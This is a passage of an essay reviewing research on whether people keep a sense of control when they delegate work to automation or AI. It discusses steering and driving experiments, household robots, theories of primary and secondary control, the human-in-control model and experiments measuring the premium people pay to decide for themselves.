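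Inoue, Takeda and Kimura answered part of this objection in 2017 by repeating Wen's experiment with people who knew about the help. The help still raised their control ratings, according to *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* (Wen, Kuroki and Asama, 2019), so the effect can occur even when people know they are being helped. But participants who know that a computer will ignore some of their mistakes may still not notice when it does, and may credit themselves with a good turn they did not make.

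Even when people have been warned in general terms that some outcomes will be automatic, they can mistakenly feel considerable control over them. In an experiment reported in *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency* (Nakashima and Kumada, 2022), 24 people pressed a key to brake a moving circle near a goal. They knew that in some trials the circle would stop near the goal whatever they did, but not which trials these were or that they made up 86% of the total. Participants rated their control over the stop at 5.5 to 6.1 out of 10 on average in these automatic trials, and only a little higher, at 6.8 to 6.9, when their key press had stopped the circle.

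Nakashima and Kumada also changed the ratings with a signal unrelated to braking. When the circle flashed at the moment of the key press, the average rating in automatic trials was 6.1, compared with 5.8 without a flash. Flashes at random moments lowered it from 5.9 to 5.5. Neither kind of flash made the circle stop closer to the goal. So ratings of control can rise without any change in the person's influence or in the result.

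*The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* describes a study by Coyle and colleagues in which participants clicked on targets while a computer guided the mouse to varying degrees. Participants knew the amount of help was changing. They still showed intentional binding with mild help but lost much of it with medium and high help. Binding is a disputed measure, and mild help preserved it rather than strengthening it. Still, this result and Ueda's both indicate that people can receive some help without losing their sense of agency, as long as they make much of the movement themselves.

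The objection is therefore right that Ueda's experiments can't show that people feel more in control after deciding to accept help, because no participant made that decision. But the version with informed participants makes it likely that people can accept help and feel more in control, at least when they keep steering and the computer's corrections blend into their own movements.

### Cars that brake and steer

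Modern cars make such corrections, and drivers can feel some of them. The review by Wen and colleagues describes a simulator study in which the system steered only when the car was leaving the road. Drivers still reported a lower sense of agency than when they drove without help. Wen and colleagues suspect that the drivers easily noticed the system intervening.

Assistance may weaken a driver's sense of control less if it does what the driver was about to do anyway. Wen, Yun and colleagues tested this with 19 men in a driving simulator (*Deceleration Assistance Mitigated the Trade-off Between Sense of Agency and Driving Performance*, 2021). The participants were driving at about 60 km/h when another car cut in front of them and suddenly slowed to 28.8 or 46.8 km/h. In half of the 40 trials, an assistance system they did not know about began braking after 100 ms and could brake for up to four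 seconds. People take about 700 ms to reach the pedal.

With help, drivers held a steadier speed afterwards and rated their own driving higher. Unlike in the dot experiment, their ratings of control did not change with better performance. Ratings of control over the car's speed averaged above 5.1 out of 7 in every condition, so the ratings may have had little room to rise. *Agency-preserving robotic assistance for grasp slip recovery in body-powered prostheses* notes that better performance may not raise the sense of agency when people already feel firmly in control without help. An experiment with 19 drivers could also have missed a small fall in the ratings.

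The sense of agency depends on the kind of help as well as the amount. The 2019 review describes a semi-automatic system for operating a construction machine remotely, which blended the operator's path with an ideal one. Performance improved, and the sense of agency stayed close to its level under manual control. When the system assisted with reaching the goal rather than with the path, the sense of agency fell sharply. Wen and colleagues conclude that operators need to see their movements reflected along the way as well as a good result at the end.

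### Robots in the home

A robot sent to fetch the post does the task itself instead of correcting a person's movements. Yang, Patel and colleagues (*Preserving Sense of Agency*, 2025) asked how much control people would expect to feel over household robots with different degrees of autonomy. Twenty-one adults aged 18 to 34, recruited at an American university, watched a video of a robot doing chores and read descriptions of four versions of it. They then answered six questions about each version, on a scale from 1 to 5, covering topics such as control, decision-making and responsibility.

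Yang and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to the answers. Its baseline is a rating of 3.4 for a robot that the user operates by remote control. The rating drops by 0.9 if the robot acts autonomously and by 2.0 if a third party programs or operates it. If both are true, the rating drops by 1.9 rather than 2.9, because the two losses overlap.

| Robot | Acts autonomously | Third party involved | Predicted rating |
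|---|---|---|---|
| User operates it | No | No | 3.4 |
| User teaches it by demonstration | Yes | No | 2.5 |
| Fully autonomous | Yes | Yes, the manufacturer | 1.5 |
| Hired professional operates it | No | Yes, the operator | 1.4 |

In the model, who shapes the robot's behaviour appears to matter more than whether the robot acts by itself. Trust could offset much of the loss, as the predicted rating for the professionally operated robot rose to 2.6 for users who trusted third parties.

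A rating of 2.5 hardly supports Yang and colleagues' claim that a robot the user has taught "highly preserved" the sense of agency. It is below the middle of the scale and almost a point below the rating for the robot that the user operates. Teaching may not explain why the taught robot was rated higher than the fully autonomous one. The taught robot was described as one that users could take over with a controller if its behaviour dissatisfied them, while the fully autonomous robot could start chores without a command. Participants may have been responding to either of these differences rather than to the teaching.

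When participants ranked the robots for particular chores, they mostly preferred the taught or fully autonomous robot for watering plants and fetching the post. For preparing a snack for a child with allergies or fetching medicine after surgery, their first choice was overwhelmingly the robot they would operate themselves. So people don't always prefer the arrangement in which they expect to feel most in control, but they prefer it more often when the risk is higher.

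None of the participants used a robot or saw one do a chore, so their ratings are predictions, and a robot's success could not have influenced how they felt. Yang and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Collier, Narayan and Admoni in which people did a grasping task with a robot. Giving the robot more autonomy improved performance but lowered people's sense of agency.

### From the joystick to the inbox

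Berberian's participants felt less agency as a computer took over choosing and entering a heading, while Wen's felt more in control as a computer discarded their mistakes. The two experiments differed in several ways, and neither tested those differences one at a time.

Wen's participants acted continuously, whereas Berberian's made one choice and confirmed it with a button. A person who steers gets constant feedback that she can't predict in detail, so she may rely more on how well things are going overall. *Time for Action* makes this argument but adds that it needs more experiments. The email handler is in a similar position when she types and the software corrects her spelling or completes her phrases. Her position is different when a whole draft appears for approval (arrangement B), unless she then works on the wording herself. When the AI sends replies under her rules (arrangement C),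 she does even less than Ueda's participants, whose control ratings fell under full automation even though they kept moving the joystick.

The experiments also differed in how visible the help was. Berberian's participants could see which steps the computer had done, and Le's participants, who reported less control when Bobby might act, had the partner's face in front of them. In the steering experiments, the help merged with the person's own movements even when she knew about it. Autocompleted words may merge with a writer's own in the same way, but the handler can't mistake a reply she never wrote for her own typing. If the steering effect depends on people mistaking the help for their own actions, it will largely disappear in B and C.

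The remaining difference is that Wen's computer made participants more successful at a task they found difficult, while Berberian and colleagues varied who did each step rather than how well the manoeuvre turned out. An AI that answers clients faster and more accurately could give the handler the same kind of evidence that things are going as she wants. But participants could see the dot reach its square within seconds, whereas she may not learn for days, if ever, whether a client is satisfied. Her aim is also less exact than the centre of a bar, and a fluent draft may change her mind about what she wanted to say. The steering experiments give some reason to expect that visible success would make her feel more in control of replies she had helped to write, but they don't show whether it would do the same for replies she had no part in writing.

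## Control over results without doing the task

The steering experiments leave open whether people can feel in control of work they had no part in. Several psychological theories, most of them much older than AI agents, imply that they can. Afiouni and Pinsonneault draw on some of these theories in their human-in-control model, which explains how a worker might hand a task to an AI and keep her sense of control.

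### Changing the world or changing oneself

Around 1980, if a person stopped trying after repeated failures and blamed bad luck or her own lack of ability, many psychologists took it as a sign that she no longer believed she could control anything. Rothbaum, Weisz and Snyder (1982), in *Changing the World and Changing the Self*, argued that she might be seeking control in another way. They distinguished *primary control*, in which people change the world to suit themselves, from *secondary control*, in which people change themselves to suit the world. Suppose clients keep writing to the email handler at weekends. She exercises primary control if she sets up an automatic reply that puts them off until Monday, and secondary control if she stops expecting an empty inbox on Monday morning.

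Secondary control can take several forms. People can predict a bad outcome to avoid disappointment, or find a meaning in it that helps them accept it. Some count on being lucky. People can also identify with someone stronger and share in that person's successes, as fans do when their team wins. Rothbaum and colleagues call this vicarious control.

Mettee's 1971 experiment suggests that people work at this kind of adjustment. Participants first failed, then did well on a test and got a chance to change their answers. Those who expected a later interview that would very likely confirm their earlier failure were more willing to spoil their correct answers than those who expected no further assessment. But participants who believed the interview was certain to confirm their failure left their correct answers alone. Rothbaum and colleagues think that people reject a success when it might raise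 hopes that they will later have to abandon. When failure is certain, a success raises no such hopes, so they have no need to reject it. Spoiling correct answers also takes effort that someone who had merely given up would not make.

Effort of this kind is evidence that people want control, but not that they feel they have it. Rothbaum and colleagues admit that nobody had yet shown that people in such situations see themselves as gaining control, and that the experimental evidence for vicarious control was mostly indirect.

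People mostly delegate to an AI to get a task done, which fits what Rothbaum and colleagues call primary control. In their scheme, people who defer to a powerful person or influence them in order to get something are exercising primary control, because they are still trying to change the world. People who attach themselves to a powerful person for the sake of the attachment are exercising secondary control. Delegation may look like this vicarious form of control because the AI is often the more capable party, and the person delegating might even feel more powerful just because her firm uses an impressive system.

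### Acting through others

The psychologist Albert Bandura called this way of getting results "proxy agency". His website defines it as influencing others who are able to act on one's behalf to bring about what one wants. "Agency" here means using influence, not the feeling of having caused something, so "proxy control" is a less confusing name. A homeowner who can't mend a pipe has proxy control over the leak if she can call a plumber who will come.

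Bandura's definition requires a person to influence whoever produces the result, as well as get a good result. In arrangement C, the handler's rules give her that influence. If the firm's IT department had written and locked the rules, clients might get the same replies, but the handler would benefit from them without having proxy control. Anyone who uses Bandura's idea to defend the results answer therefore has to say that people feel in control when they can get the results they want, not merely when those results occur.

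Miller's *Controllability and Human Stress* (1979) reviewed experiments on unpleasant events and offered the "minimax hypothesis" to explain why control makes such events less stressful. According to this hypothesis, people who control an unpleasant event believe that relief depends on something stable, their own response, so they can count on keeping the worst possible danger to a minimum. The same reasoning gives people a motive to yield control when someone else's response is a more dependable safeguard than their own. A nervous passenger, for example, limits the worst outcome by leaving the controls to the pilot.

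Minimax reasoning can favour delegation even when the AI's mistakes cost more on average. Suppose mistakes cost the firm €40 a day on average when the handler writes the replies and €60 when the AI does. When she is exhausted, she might promise a client something that costs €5,000, but the AI's refund limit and other rules keep its worst day to €500. She should then write the replies herself if she wants the lowest average cost, but hand them over if she wants to limit the worst case. The same reasoning explains why her rules don't let the AI reply to clients who have mentioned a lawyer, since a single bad reply could cost more than a year of clumsy ones about delivery dates.

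Some of Miller's evidence fits poorly with the results answer. People seemed to prefer administering an unpleasant event to themselves over having it administered to them. They were also calmer while waiting for an event they could control, even compared with people who could predict it equally well but not control it. So knowing what will happen doesn't seem to be as good as having some control over it. Miller would reply that people value their own response because they believe it is dependable, and would value someone else's as much if they believed the same of it. The review points out methodological weaknesses and gaps in the data, and a late reply to a client is a much milder threat than the events in these experiments.

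A more recent finding fits Miller's pattern. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants were more likely to delegate when they believed the AI was accurate, and less likely when they felt confident in their own judgement. However, this is only evidence about when people delegate, and they may feel less in control afterwards.

### Augment, duplicate, delegate or withdraw

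Accountability and delegation leave a worker needing more control than she feels she has. In the 2022 version of Afiouni and Pinsonneault's model, she closes this gap by reshaping her own job, a practice management researchers call job crafting. The changes begin with her tasks, then spread to her skills, her relationships with colleagues, and finally her idea of what the job is.

How a person changes a task depends on whether they trust the AI with that particular task and whether they seek primary or secondary control. Afiouni and Pinsonneault adapt this scheme from the psychologist Bryant's model of perceived control. The two factors together give four possible responses.

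| | She trusts the AI with the task | She distrusts the AI with the task |
|---|---|---|
| Primary control | Augment: she and the AI work on it together | Duplicate: she does the AI's part again herself |
| Secondary control | Delegate: she leaves the AI to its part and enjoys the benefit | Withdraw: she distances herself from the task |

If a worker augments when handling a complaint about a damaged delivery, the AI searches two years of orders and messages for what went wrong, and she uses what it finds to write a better reply than she could have written alone. She still checks the dates, because a complaint is critical and Afiouni and Pinsonneault expect workers to verify the AI's share of such tasks as far as they can. If she duplicates, she ignores the AI's draft, looks up the order and writes her own reply, which takes as long as it did before the firm bought the system. With a trivial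 message, she might not bother to duplicate and would quietly stop using the AI for it.

If she delegates, she lets the AI answer every question about delivery dates and gets on with other work. She and the AI may use each other's finished output, but neither learns from the other. Her sense of control comes from "savoring" an arrangement she trusts and doesn't want to change. She might instead withdraw because she thinks the AI handles refunds badly but cannot stop the firm from using it. She then persuades a colleague to take over the refunds, or she stops opening the sent folder and no longer expects the replies to be good. Afiouni and Pinsonneault think withdrawing can also give her a sense of control, because it protects her from expectations the system won't meet. They warn that a worker who keeps withdrawing from critical tasks may become alienated and eventually withdraw from the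 job.

Delegation and withdrawal can look identical to an observer, because in both cases the AI sends the refunds and the handler doesn't check them. A manager who saw only the usage figures could not tell whether the handler was content or had stopped caring. The manager would have to ask her, or see what she did when a client got the wrong amount.

Afiouni and Pinsonneault's classification of delegation as secondary control is questionable. Rothbaum and colleagues distinguish primary from secondary control by two criteria, which usually agree. One is whether the person aims to change the world or to fit in with it. The other is whether she sees herself or something else as the most powerful agent in the situation. The criteria conflict when the handler delegates, because she aims to change the world by getting clients their money but relies on an agent that may be better than she is at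 providing it. Rothbaum and colleagues call the aim the key difference, and by that test delegating for the sake of a result is primary control.

Whether delegation counts as primary or secondary control affects what the model predicts. Afiouni and Pinsonneault expect workers to try primary control first and turn to secondary control if that isn't enough. If delegation is secondary, it should usually be a fallback. It would then be hard to explain a handler who happily gives up the refunds on the first morning, though she doesn't seem unusual.

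The paper's one extended example is also a case of augmentation. A radiologist trusts an AI's reports on mammograms but still quickly checks each image. She makes fewer diagnostic errors and spends more time with patients. She then learns to assist in procedures the AI can't perform, and comes to see her job as treating people with cancer instead of analysing images. She may well feel in control, but she has kept a part in the old task and gained new ones, so her case is weak evidence that delegation alone would have the same effect.

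### Trust against direct control

Afiouni and Pinsonneault (2023), in *Human-in-Control*, treat trust in the AI's ability and direct control over the task as opposed forces. The two combine in an expectation about whether delegation will succeed. For example, the handler might expect success with delivery dates because she trusts the AI to look them up, and with refunds because she still enters the amount herself. The expectation then leads her to one of several ways of seeking control. (The paper announces four and names five: expansive, opportunistic, investigative, preventive and disengaging.)

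This version allows more clearly for failure. In 2022, Afiouni and Pinsonneault described workers who would probably keep switching responses until they felt in control. In the 2023 version, workers' states range from augmenting their control to reducing it, and in extreme cases workers slide into "uncontrollability". None of these states is permanent, since feedback may prompt a worker to adjust. If the AI sends three clients the wrong delivery date in a week, the handler's expectation of success should fall, and her way of seeking control may change too.

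### Workers who want AI and can't have it

The 2026 version by Afiouni and Pinsonneault adds the concept of "contextual congruence", the fit between how much a worker wants to delegate to AI and what her workplace encourages or allows. The handler's situation is congruent if she wants to delegate and her firm supports it, or if she prefers to write her own replies and the firm lets her. It is incongruent if the firm makes her use an AI she doesn't want or forbids one she wants.

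Research on adapting to technology has mostly studied workers who must use a new system. Afiouni and Pinsonneault extend it to workers who are deprived of one. Suppose the handler used an AI for refunds in her last job, and her new firm bans it. She now does every step herself, so she has more direct control over the task than before. Yet she may feel less able to answer sixty clients by six o'clock, and she knows that the AI she isn't allowed to use would help.

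Afiouni and Pinsonneault identify four pathways by which workers negotiate how they and the AI divide direct control of the task. Each pathway combines primary and secondary control differently, and workers use it to maintain, restore or enhance their personal control. A mixture suits delegation better than the 2022 grid did, because the handler uses both kinds of control. She changes her surroundings (primary control) when she writes rules for the AI, and changes herself (secondary control) when she gets used to its slightly stiff tone.

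Earlier research gives the idea of congruence some support. According to *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), Adam and colleagues found that people perceived more control and were more satisfied when they started the delegation themselves. When the system started it, people could react against the loss of freedom. This finding also fits the do-or-decide answer. If delegation preserves the sense of control only when a person has chosen it, the choice may matter more than the results. To separate the effect of choice from that of congruence, researchers would have to include people who wanted to delegate but whose employer had already made the decision for them, since their situation would be congruent without their having chosen it.

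### Do people chiefly want results?

The case for delegation assumes that people mainly want results, that an agent they trust makes those results more likely, and that they can still correct the agent or take the task back. If all three are true, a person who hands over a task keeps what matters to her and has little reason to feel less in control.

The first premise seems most plausible for dull work. Ghia and Cerquitelli (2026) analysed ratings of 171 workplace tasks by 202 workers, using a scale based on David Graeber's theory of "bullshit jobs". The more pointless a task seemed, the more workers wanted to delegate it to AI and the less human oversight they thought it needed. This supports delegation but only partly supports the premise, because someone who thinks a weekly report is pointless mainly wants to be rid of it and may not care whether the AI writes it well. The premise requires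 tasks whose results matter to people but whose steps don't, such as paying refunds.

Feeling in control may take more than confidence in the result. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) describes the decision to use AI as often involving a trade-off between the quality of the outcome and perceived control, which implies that the two are different. A 1976 experiment by Neufeld, described by Rothbaum and colleagues, suggests that it also matters whose method people think they are using. All participants used the same technique, clearing the mind, to cope with a violent film. Those who thought they were relying on their own strategy reported more confidence than those who thought they were using an effective technique devised by the experimenter.

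A defender can answer that people trust their own methods more, so confidence in the result explains even Neufeld's finding. That is possible, although the second group had been told that the experimenter's technique worked. It seems safer to narrow the premise. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), participants often described arrangements in which the AI did much of the work and people kept authority at the important decision points. The study therefore treats how much of a task the AI carries out, how involved the person stays, and how far the AI directs the activity as separate factors. People who wanted the AI to lead more also wanted more automation, but wanting to collaborate with the AI was not associated with wanting more or less automation. On this evidence, people may care a good deal about who makes the decisions even if they care little about who carries out the steps.

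A more troubling objection is that people may come to want whatever they get. Rothbaum and colleagues cite a study of men whose low numbers in the American draft lottery meant that the army would probably call them up. These men were more likely to play down the jobs, studies and travel they stood to lose. In another study, children thought less of toys once adults had forbidden them. Rothbaum and colleagues count such changes in preference as secondary control. The handler may likewise decide, after six months of bland AI replies, that she never cared much about tone. She then gets the results she wants only because she wants less, which an observer might call resignation.

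Rothbaum and colleagues reply that resignation and secondary control differ in effort. People who have given up stop trying, whereas people who seek secondary control persist, even at something that looks self-defeating. They add that it isn't crucial whether the second process is called "control", since the dispute is really about what motivates it. That is a fair answer about motives, but it doesn't show that delegation preserves control over *results*. A better answer is that people can delegate without lowering their standards. The handler can write down beforehand what a good reply should contain and later judge the AI's work against it. If the replies meet that standard, she hasn't resigned herself to anything. But if they are acceptable only because she has since lowered it, she has lost some control over results, even though her sense of control may be intact.

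### Does a trusted agent make results likelier?

Trust is an expectation that the agent may not meet. That expectation may be enough for the feeling of control, because a handler who wrongly believes that her AI pays every refund correctly can feel as secure as one who is right. But the second premise is about results, and it is true only if she trusts the agent for good reasons. In Afiouni and Pinsonneault's model, trust can break down after repeated errors, but this helps only if the worker finds out about them. The delegating worker in the model has stepped out of the AI's loop, so it is hard for her to notice them.

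The premise also leaves out predictability. In *DoubleAgents* (2025), people used an AI system that tracked the state of a task, allocated time slots and worked out next steps. Their average comfort with letting it plan rose from about 5 to about 6.5 on a seven-point scale, which they attributed to its behaviour becoming more predictable and easier to understand. Comfort is not the same as a sense of control, and participants may have become more comfortable because they were used to the system. Still, an experiment by Glass and Singer, described by Rothbaum and colleagues, makes the participants' explanation credible. People who heard loud noises at fixed intervals made fewer errors on a task than people who heard equally loud and frequent noises at random intervals.

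Predictable faults may therefore do less damage to the sense of control than random ones. Suppose one AI mishandles every order that arrives in two parcels, which is one message in twenty. Another makes a mistake in one message in forty, with no pattern. The second is more reliable, but any message it sends might be wrong. Because the handler knows the first AI's weakness, she can improve the result by telling it to leave split orders to her, and then she has little to worry about.

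Miller's argument adds a further condition, because an agent can make good results more likely but the worst result worse. For example, an AI might answer routine messages without mistakes but one day admit legal liability to an angry client. A person who thinks in terms of the worst case would then feel less secure, despite the better average. Delegating only part of the work would address this. Afiouni and Pinsonneault allow for it when they distinguish critical from non-critical tasks and treat trust in the AI as specific to a particular task. With that limit, the premise supports handing over the delivery dates but not the whole inbox.

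### Can the person still correct it or take it back?

The third premise doesn't require people to step in often. Miller's review found that potential control, which people have but don't use, also seems to reduce arousal. If this carries over to office work, the handler may feel calmer because she can stop the AI, even if she goes months without doing so.

But people can also overestimate a power they have never used. Rothbaum and colleagues point out that people have "the luxury of believing" in their control as long as nothing forces them to exercise it. If they are then tested and fail, they are especially likely to feel that they control nothing. A handler who has never tried the stop button may discover, when she first needs it, that forty wrong refunds have already gone out. This suggests letting her test the button on an ordinary day, when a failure would do little harm.

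Afiouni and Pinsonneault note that accountable workers may be unable to see an AI's reasoning and may barely influence its use. The handler who approves drafts without access to the stock list has the right to reject a false delivery date but no way to recognise one. Rothbaum and colleagues cite work by Rodin, Rennert and Solomon in which participants could make choices that affected the outcome but lacked the information to choose well. The choices raised their stress and lowered their self-esteem. These effects disappeared when the researchers told participants that nobody expected them to do well. An accountable worker is expected to do well, so a nominal right to intervene could leave her feeling worse than no right at all.

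Afiouni and Pinsonneault respond that managers and regulators should clarify where human accountability ends. The handler could answer for her rules and the checks she has time to make, and the firm could answer for everything else. This would reduce the gap, but only her employer or the law can make that change, and she can't bring it about by savouring the arrangement, however much she trusts the AI.

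Loss of skill threatens the same premise more slowly. A person can take a task back only if they can still do it, and Afiouni and Pinsonneault acknowledge that workers who stop using a skill may lose it. They mention accidents in which pilots reacted wrongly when an autopilot didn't behave as expected. After two years of arrangement C, the handler may no longer know the refund policy well enough to apply it when the AI breaks down. She would still have the authority to take over, but she would be less able to use it.

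Within the model, the usual reply that workers gain new skills in place of the old ones, as the radiologist did, fits augmentation much better than delegation. Afiouni and Pinsonneault expect workers who seek control by "obtaining", the process behind augmentation, to be the most likely to learn something new, and they list skill loss as a risk of savoring and of withdrawal. The worker whose sense of control depends most on being able to take the task back is therefore among those most at risk of losing that ability. She could protect it by answering a few clients herself each week, but she would then be keeping some of the task and no longer relying on delegation alone.

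### What would count against the model?

The human-in-control model is still only a theory. In the 2022 version, Afiouni and Pinsonneault called for empirical studies to test it and adapt it to different occupations. They also left open whether secondary control remains viable when AI is highly autonomous, a question that now applies to any worker whose agent runs for hours without her.

In the 2022 version, workers can reach a sense of control by using AI, working around it or avoiding it, and if one response fails they can try another. If a worker delegated tasks and felt helpless, a defender of this version could therefore always say that she hadn't finished adapting. To test it properly, researchers would have to say in advance which workers should feel in control and by when.

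Suppose researchers recruit email handlers who want to delegate, and randomly assign them either to write replies themselves or to let an AI send them. Both groups get equally good results and see the same reports of those results. The delegating group trusts the AI, can stop it in time, and has practised doing so. This makes all three premises as close to true as possible. If, after several months, the delegating group still rated its ability to deliver the outcomes it wanted clearly lower than the other group did, that would be strong evidence against the claim that delegation preserves control. The 2026 version would also be harder to defend if handlers who wanted the AI but were denied it felt no less in control than handlers who had never wanted it.

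The wording of the questions would matter as much as the design. The fair test of the model is to ask a handler whether she can make sure that clients get the right refund, not whether last week's refunds were her doing. A "no" to the second question would not count against the model.

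## The value people place on deciding for themselves

The email handler could leave every refund to an AI that makes fewer mistakes than she does, yet she may keep handling them herself. She may wrongly believe that she gets better results, expect to feel less in control if she hands them over, or value deciding for its own sake. Economists and psychologists have tried to tell these motives apart by seeing who will give something up to keep a decision.

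The *control premium* is how much expected payoff a person will give up to keep a decision. Suppose a correct choice wins €10. If the person has a 60% chance of choosing correctly, deciding for herself is worth €6 on average. Delegating to an agent with a 70% chance would be worth €7, so keeping the decision costs her €1 on average. If she would still decide for herself when the agent has an 80% chance, but would delegate when it has a 90% chance, her premium is between €2 and €3.

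Her beliefs matter as much as the true odds. If she thinks her own chance is 75%, she expects to gain 50 cents by choosing for herself, so she isn't knowingly paying for control. An experimenter who looked only at the true odds would mistake her overconfidence for a preference for deciding for herself.

### Betting on oneself

Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, therefore measured beliefs separately from choices. Their participants, mostly students, each had an anonymous partner who would take a different quiz. They saw each question from both quizzes for 15 seconds and estimated the chance that they, or their partner, would answer it correctly. They then made a series of choices between two bets. One paid $20 if they later got a particular question right, and the other paid $20 if their partner got a different question right. The screen showed their estimates, so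 someone who had given herself 60% and her partner 70% could see that betting on herself meant giving up $2 on average.

Based on those estimates, participants would have earned most by betting on themselves in 56.4% of the choices. They did so in 64.9%, and the average participant was willing to give up 8% to 15% of expected earnings. According to the 2012 version of the paper, there was little sign that this premium shrank when participants also learned how confident their partner was, how the partner had scored on an earlier quiz and how many people had answered the question correctly. This suggests that participants were not betting on themselves mainly because they knew less about their partner's ability than their own. Most behaved as if they would give up a fixed amount to bet on themselves, and the most common amount was zero. Just over a quarter paid a positive premium, and some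 paid to avoid relying on themselves.

These participants never gave up a decision, because they placed the bet themselves and took their own quiz either way. They paid to have their winnings depend on their own work, which is closer to direct task control than to decision authority.

### Keeping the right to decide

In *The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2013), participants often kept authority they could have handed to someone else, even when delegating was in their material interest. People with authority also put in more effort than was worthwhile for them, and many subordinates put in too little. Fehr and colleagues considered whether regret could explain such behaviour. People might keep authority to avoid what the paper's appendix calls "overrule regret", which a subordinate may feel when the person in charge disregards his recommendation. In a lecture on the study,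 Fehr (2010) instead stressed loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain, because it predicted who kept authority. If that is right, a handler who has always paid the refunds should be more reluctant to give that task to an AI than a new colleague would be to leave it with an AI that already does it.

People may also keep authority as a sensible precaution against an agent who might do a poor job. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, designed a game to rule out this explanation. A "principal" starts with the right to run a project and can pass it to an "agent". Whoever holds the right chooses one of two versions of the project and how much effort to put in. Effort uses up points but raises the chance of success. The principal states the lowest effort at which she would let the agent take over, and he gets the right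 only if he has committed to at least that much. Her minimum is therefore the effort at which she is indifferent between keeping the right and passing it on, whatever she expects of him.

In one of the ten games, success paid the principal 220 points in the version she preferred and 190 in the version the agent preferred. Failure paid her 100. If she kept the decision and put in an effort of 60, which cost 36 points, she could expect

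0.6 × 220 + 0.4 × 100 − 36 = 136 points.

An agent who chose his own version and put in an effort of 40 would bring her the same amount at no cost to her:

0.4 × 190 + 0.6 × 100 = 136 points.

A principal who cared only about her average payoff would therefore delegate at 40. If she insisted on at least 60, she would be demanding a gamble worth 154 points in exchange for one worth 136, and her control premium would be the difference, 18 points.

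Principals may also have disliked risk or cared about the agent's payoff, so Bartling and colleagues later had them price both gambles without telling them that the gambles came from their own earlier choices. If the right to decide had no value in itself, the two prices should have matched. On average, the 69 principals priced the delegation gamble 16.7% higher, and 83% of them put the higher price on it. Measured in expected payoff, as in the definition above, the gap was 7.1%.

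The premium roughly doubled when the researchers doubled the stakes, so it was not a small fixed sum that would stop mattering in bigger decisions. It was also higher when the principal and the agent wanted similar things, the opposite of what we would expect if principals mainly wanted power over an opponent. Bartling and colleagues suggest that people are more comfortable making a decision that also suits the other person. They found no link between the premium and loss aversion, which counts against the explanation in Fehr's lecture.

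They also asked principals how much they would pay to roll the dice that settled their winnings, instead of letting the experimenter do it. Rolling dice involves no decision, and 91% would pay nothing to do it. Owens's participants did pay to have their winnings depend on their own answers, so people may want their judgement or skill to count but care little about carrying out steps that require neither. A handler who feels this way would give up pressing "send" without asking for anything in return, but might want something in return for no longer judging complaints.

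### An algorithm that charges a fee

The agents in these experiments were people, but *The intrinsic value of choice* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2017) used computer algorithms, and its participants knew this. Fifty people repeatedly chose between two shapes. In one block, the right shape won them £10, and in another it saved them from losing £10. The shapes followed no pattern, so everyone was right half the time. After 120 rounds, participants could pay an algorithm to choose for them, with a different success rate and fee each time. They owed the fee only when the algorithm was right. In the block with gains, an algorithm with a 90% success rate and a £3 fee was therefore worth 0.9 × £7 = £6.30 on average, compared with £5 for guessing.

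Delegating was the better option in half of the rounds, but participants delegated in only about 29%. They kept the choice almost half the time when delegating was better, and delegated only 5% of the time when it was worse. On average, an algorithm had to be worth £8.15 before participants were as likely to use it as to choose for themselves, a premium of £3.15. Participants believed they were right 57% of the time, and allowing for this overconfidence reduced the premium to £2.50. For losses, the premium was £4.18, or £3.53 after allowing for overconfidence. These figures were not reliably different from those for gains, so people didn't seem to hand over unpleasant choices to escape regret.

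These are large sums for choosing between meaningless shapes, and participants may have given up some of the money to follow hunches. They saw each pair before deciding whether to delegate, and the instructions had told them to look for rules, "if any". Someone who felt sure about one pair could keep that choice because she expected to win, even if she rated herself at 57% overall. A single estimate given at the end can't correct for this. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also conclude that participants knew they were losing money, because their estimates of how well they had delegated were accurate on average. But individuals' estimates matched their actual records only loosely (correlations of 0.27 and 0.38), so many participants probably misjudged how well they had delegated.

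### When choosing can't improve the result

In *Choosing (not) to choose*, Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026) gave 1,422 people online a series of choices between two gambles, adjusting the prize in one until each person found the two about equally attractive. Participants then said whether, at various prices, they would choose between these two gambles themselves or let a stranger choose for them. Someone who likes both gambles equally can't expect a better result from making the choice, so any money she pays to make it reflects the value she places on deciding for herself.

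On average, participants gave up 5% of the gamble's expected value to choose for themselves. Preferences varied, with 53.8% paying to choose, 19.1% unwilling to pay either way, and 27.1% paying to have the stranger choose. Those who wanted to choose gave up 14% of the expected value, and those who wanted to delegate gave up 9%. Some people may have good reason to delegate. *Formalizing the fundamental Faustian bargain* describes people who are bad at deciding and give up their freedom of choice, even to coercive leaders, in exchange for economic security.

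In *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) argue that choosing is unlikely to give people the illusion that they can improve their chances, and that people value choice simply because it gets them better or preferred options. The first claim agrees with the dice result, but the second is hard to reconcile with the people who paid to choose between two gambles they liked equally.

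The remaining explanation is the wish to feel in control. *Self-choice preference* (2021), a study in *Acta Psychologica*, examined the common view that people keep decisions mainly to retain authority and control. It found that people delegated too little regardless of how much control they felt. If so, the feeling of control can't be what sustains the habit. The finding is weaker evidence against the wish for that feeling, because people may keep decisions in the hope of feeling in control and go on hoping even when they don't.

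Some of the participants in Freundt and colleagues' study filled in established questionnaires, including one on how much a person desires control in general. None of the scores reliably predicted how much people paid to choose. This further weakens the second explanation, although answers to a general questionnaire often correspond poorly to choices made for money.

The contrary evidence comes from *Internal control beliefs shape positive affect and associated neural dynamics*. Participants who felt a greater difference in control between two tasks were more willing to forgo money for the one that gave them more control, but the correlation was weak (0.26) and only just significant on a one-tailed test. Pride correlated more strongly with choice (0.47). Participants who had responded with more pride were more likely to pick the high-control task when both tasks offered the same money, which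 may mean that people want credit for a good result as much as they want to feel in control of it.

Some of the premium may come more from who would decide instead than from the value of deciding. In an experiment with 195 people, Freundt and colleagues replaced the stranger with a coin toss, and the average premium fell from 67 points to 33. Perhaps people dislike having another person decide for them and mind a coin toss less. They may also feel that the coin doesn't take the choice away from them, because they chose to toss it.

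### An algorithm or a person?

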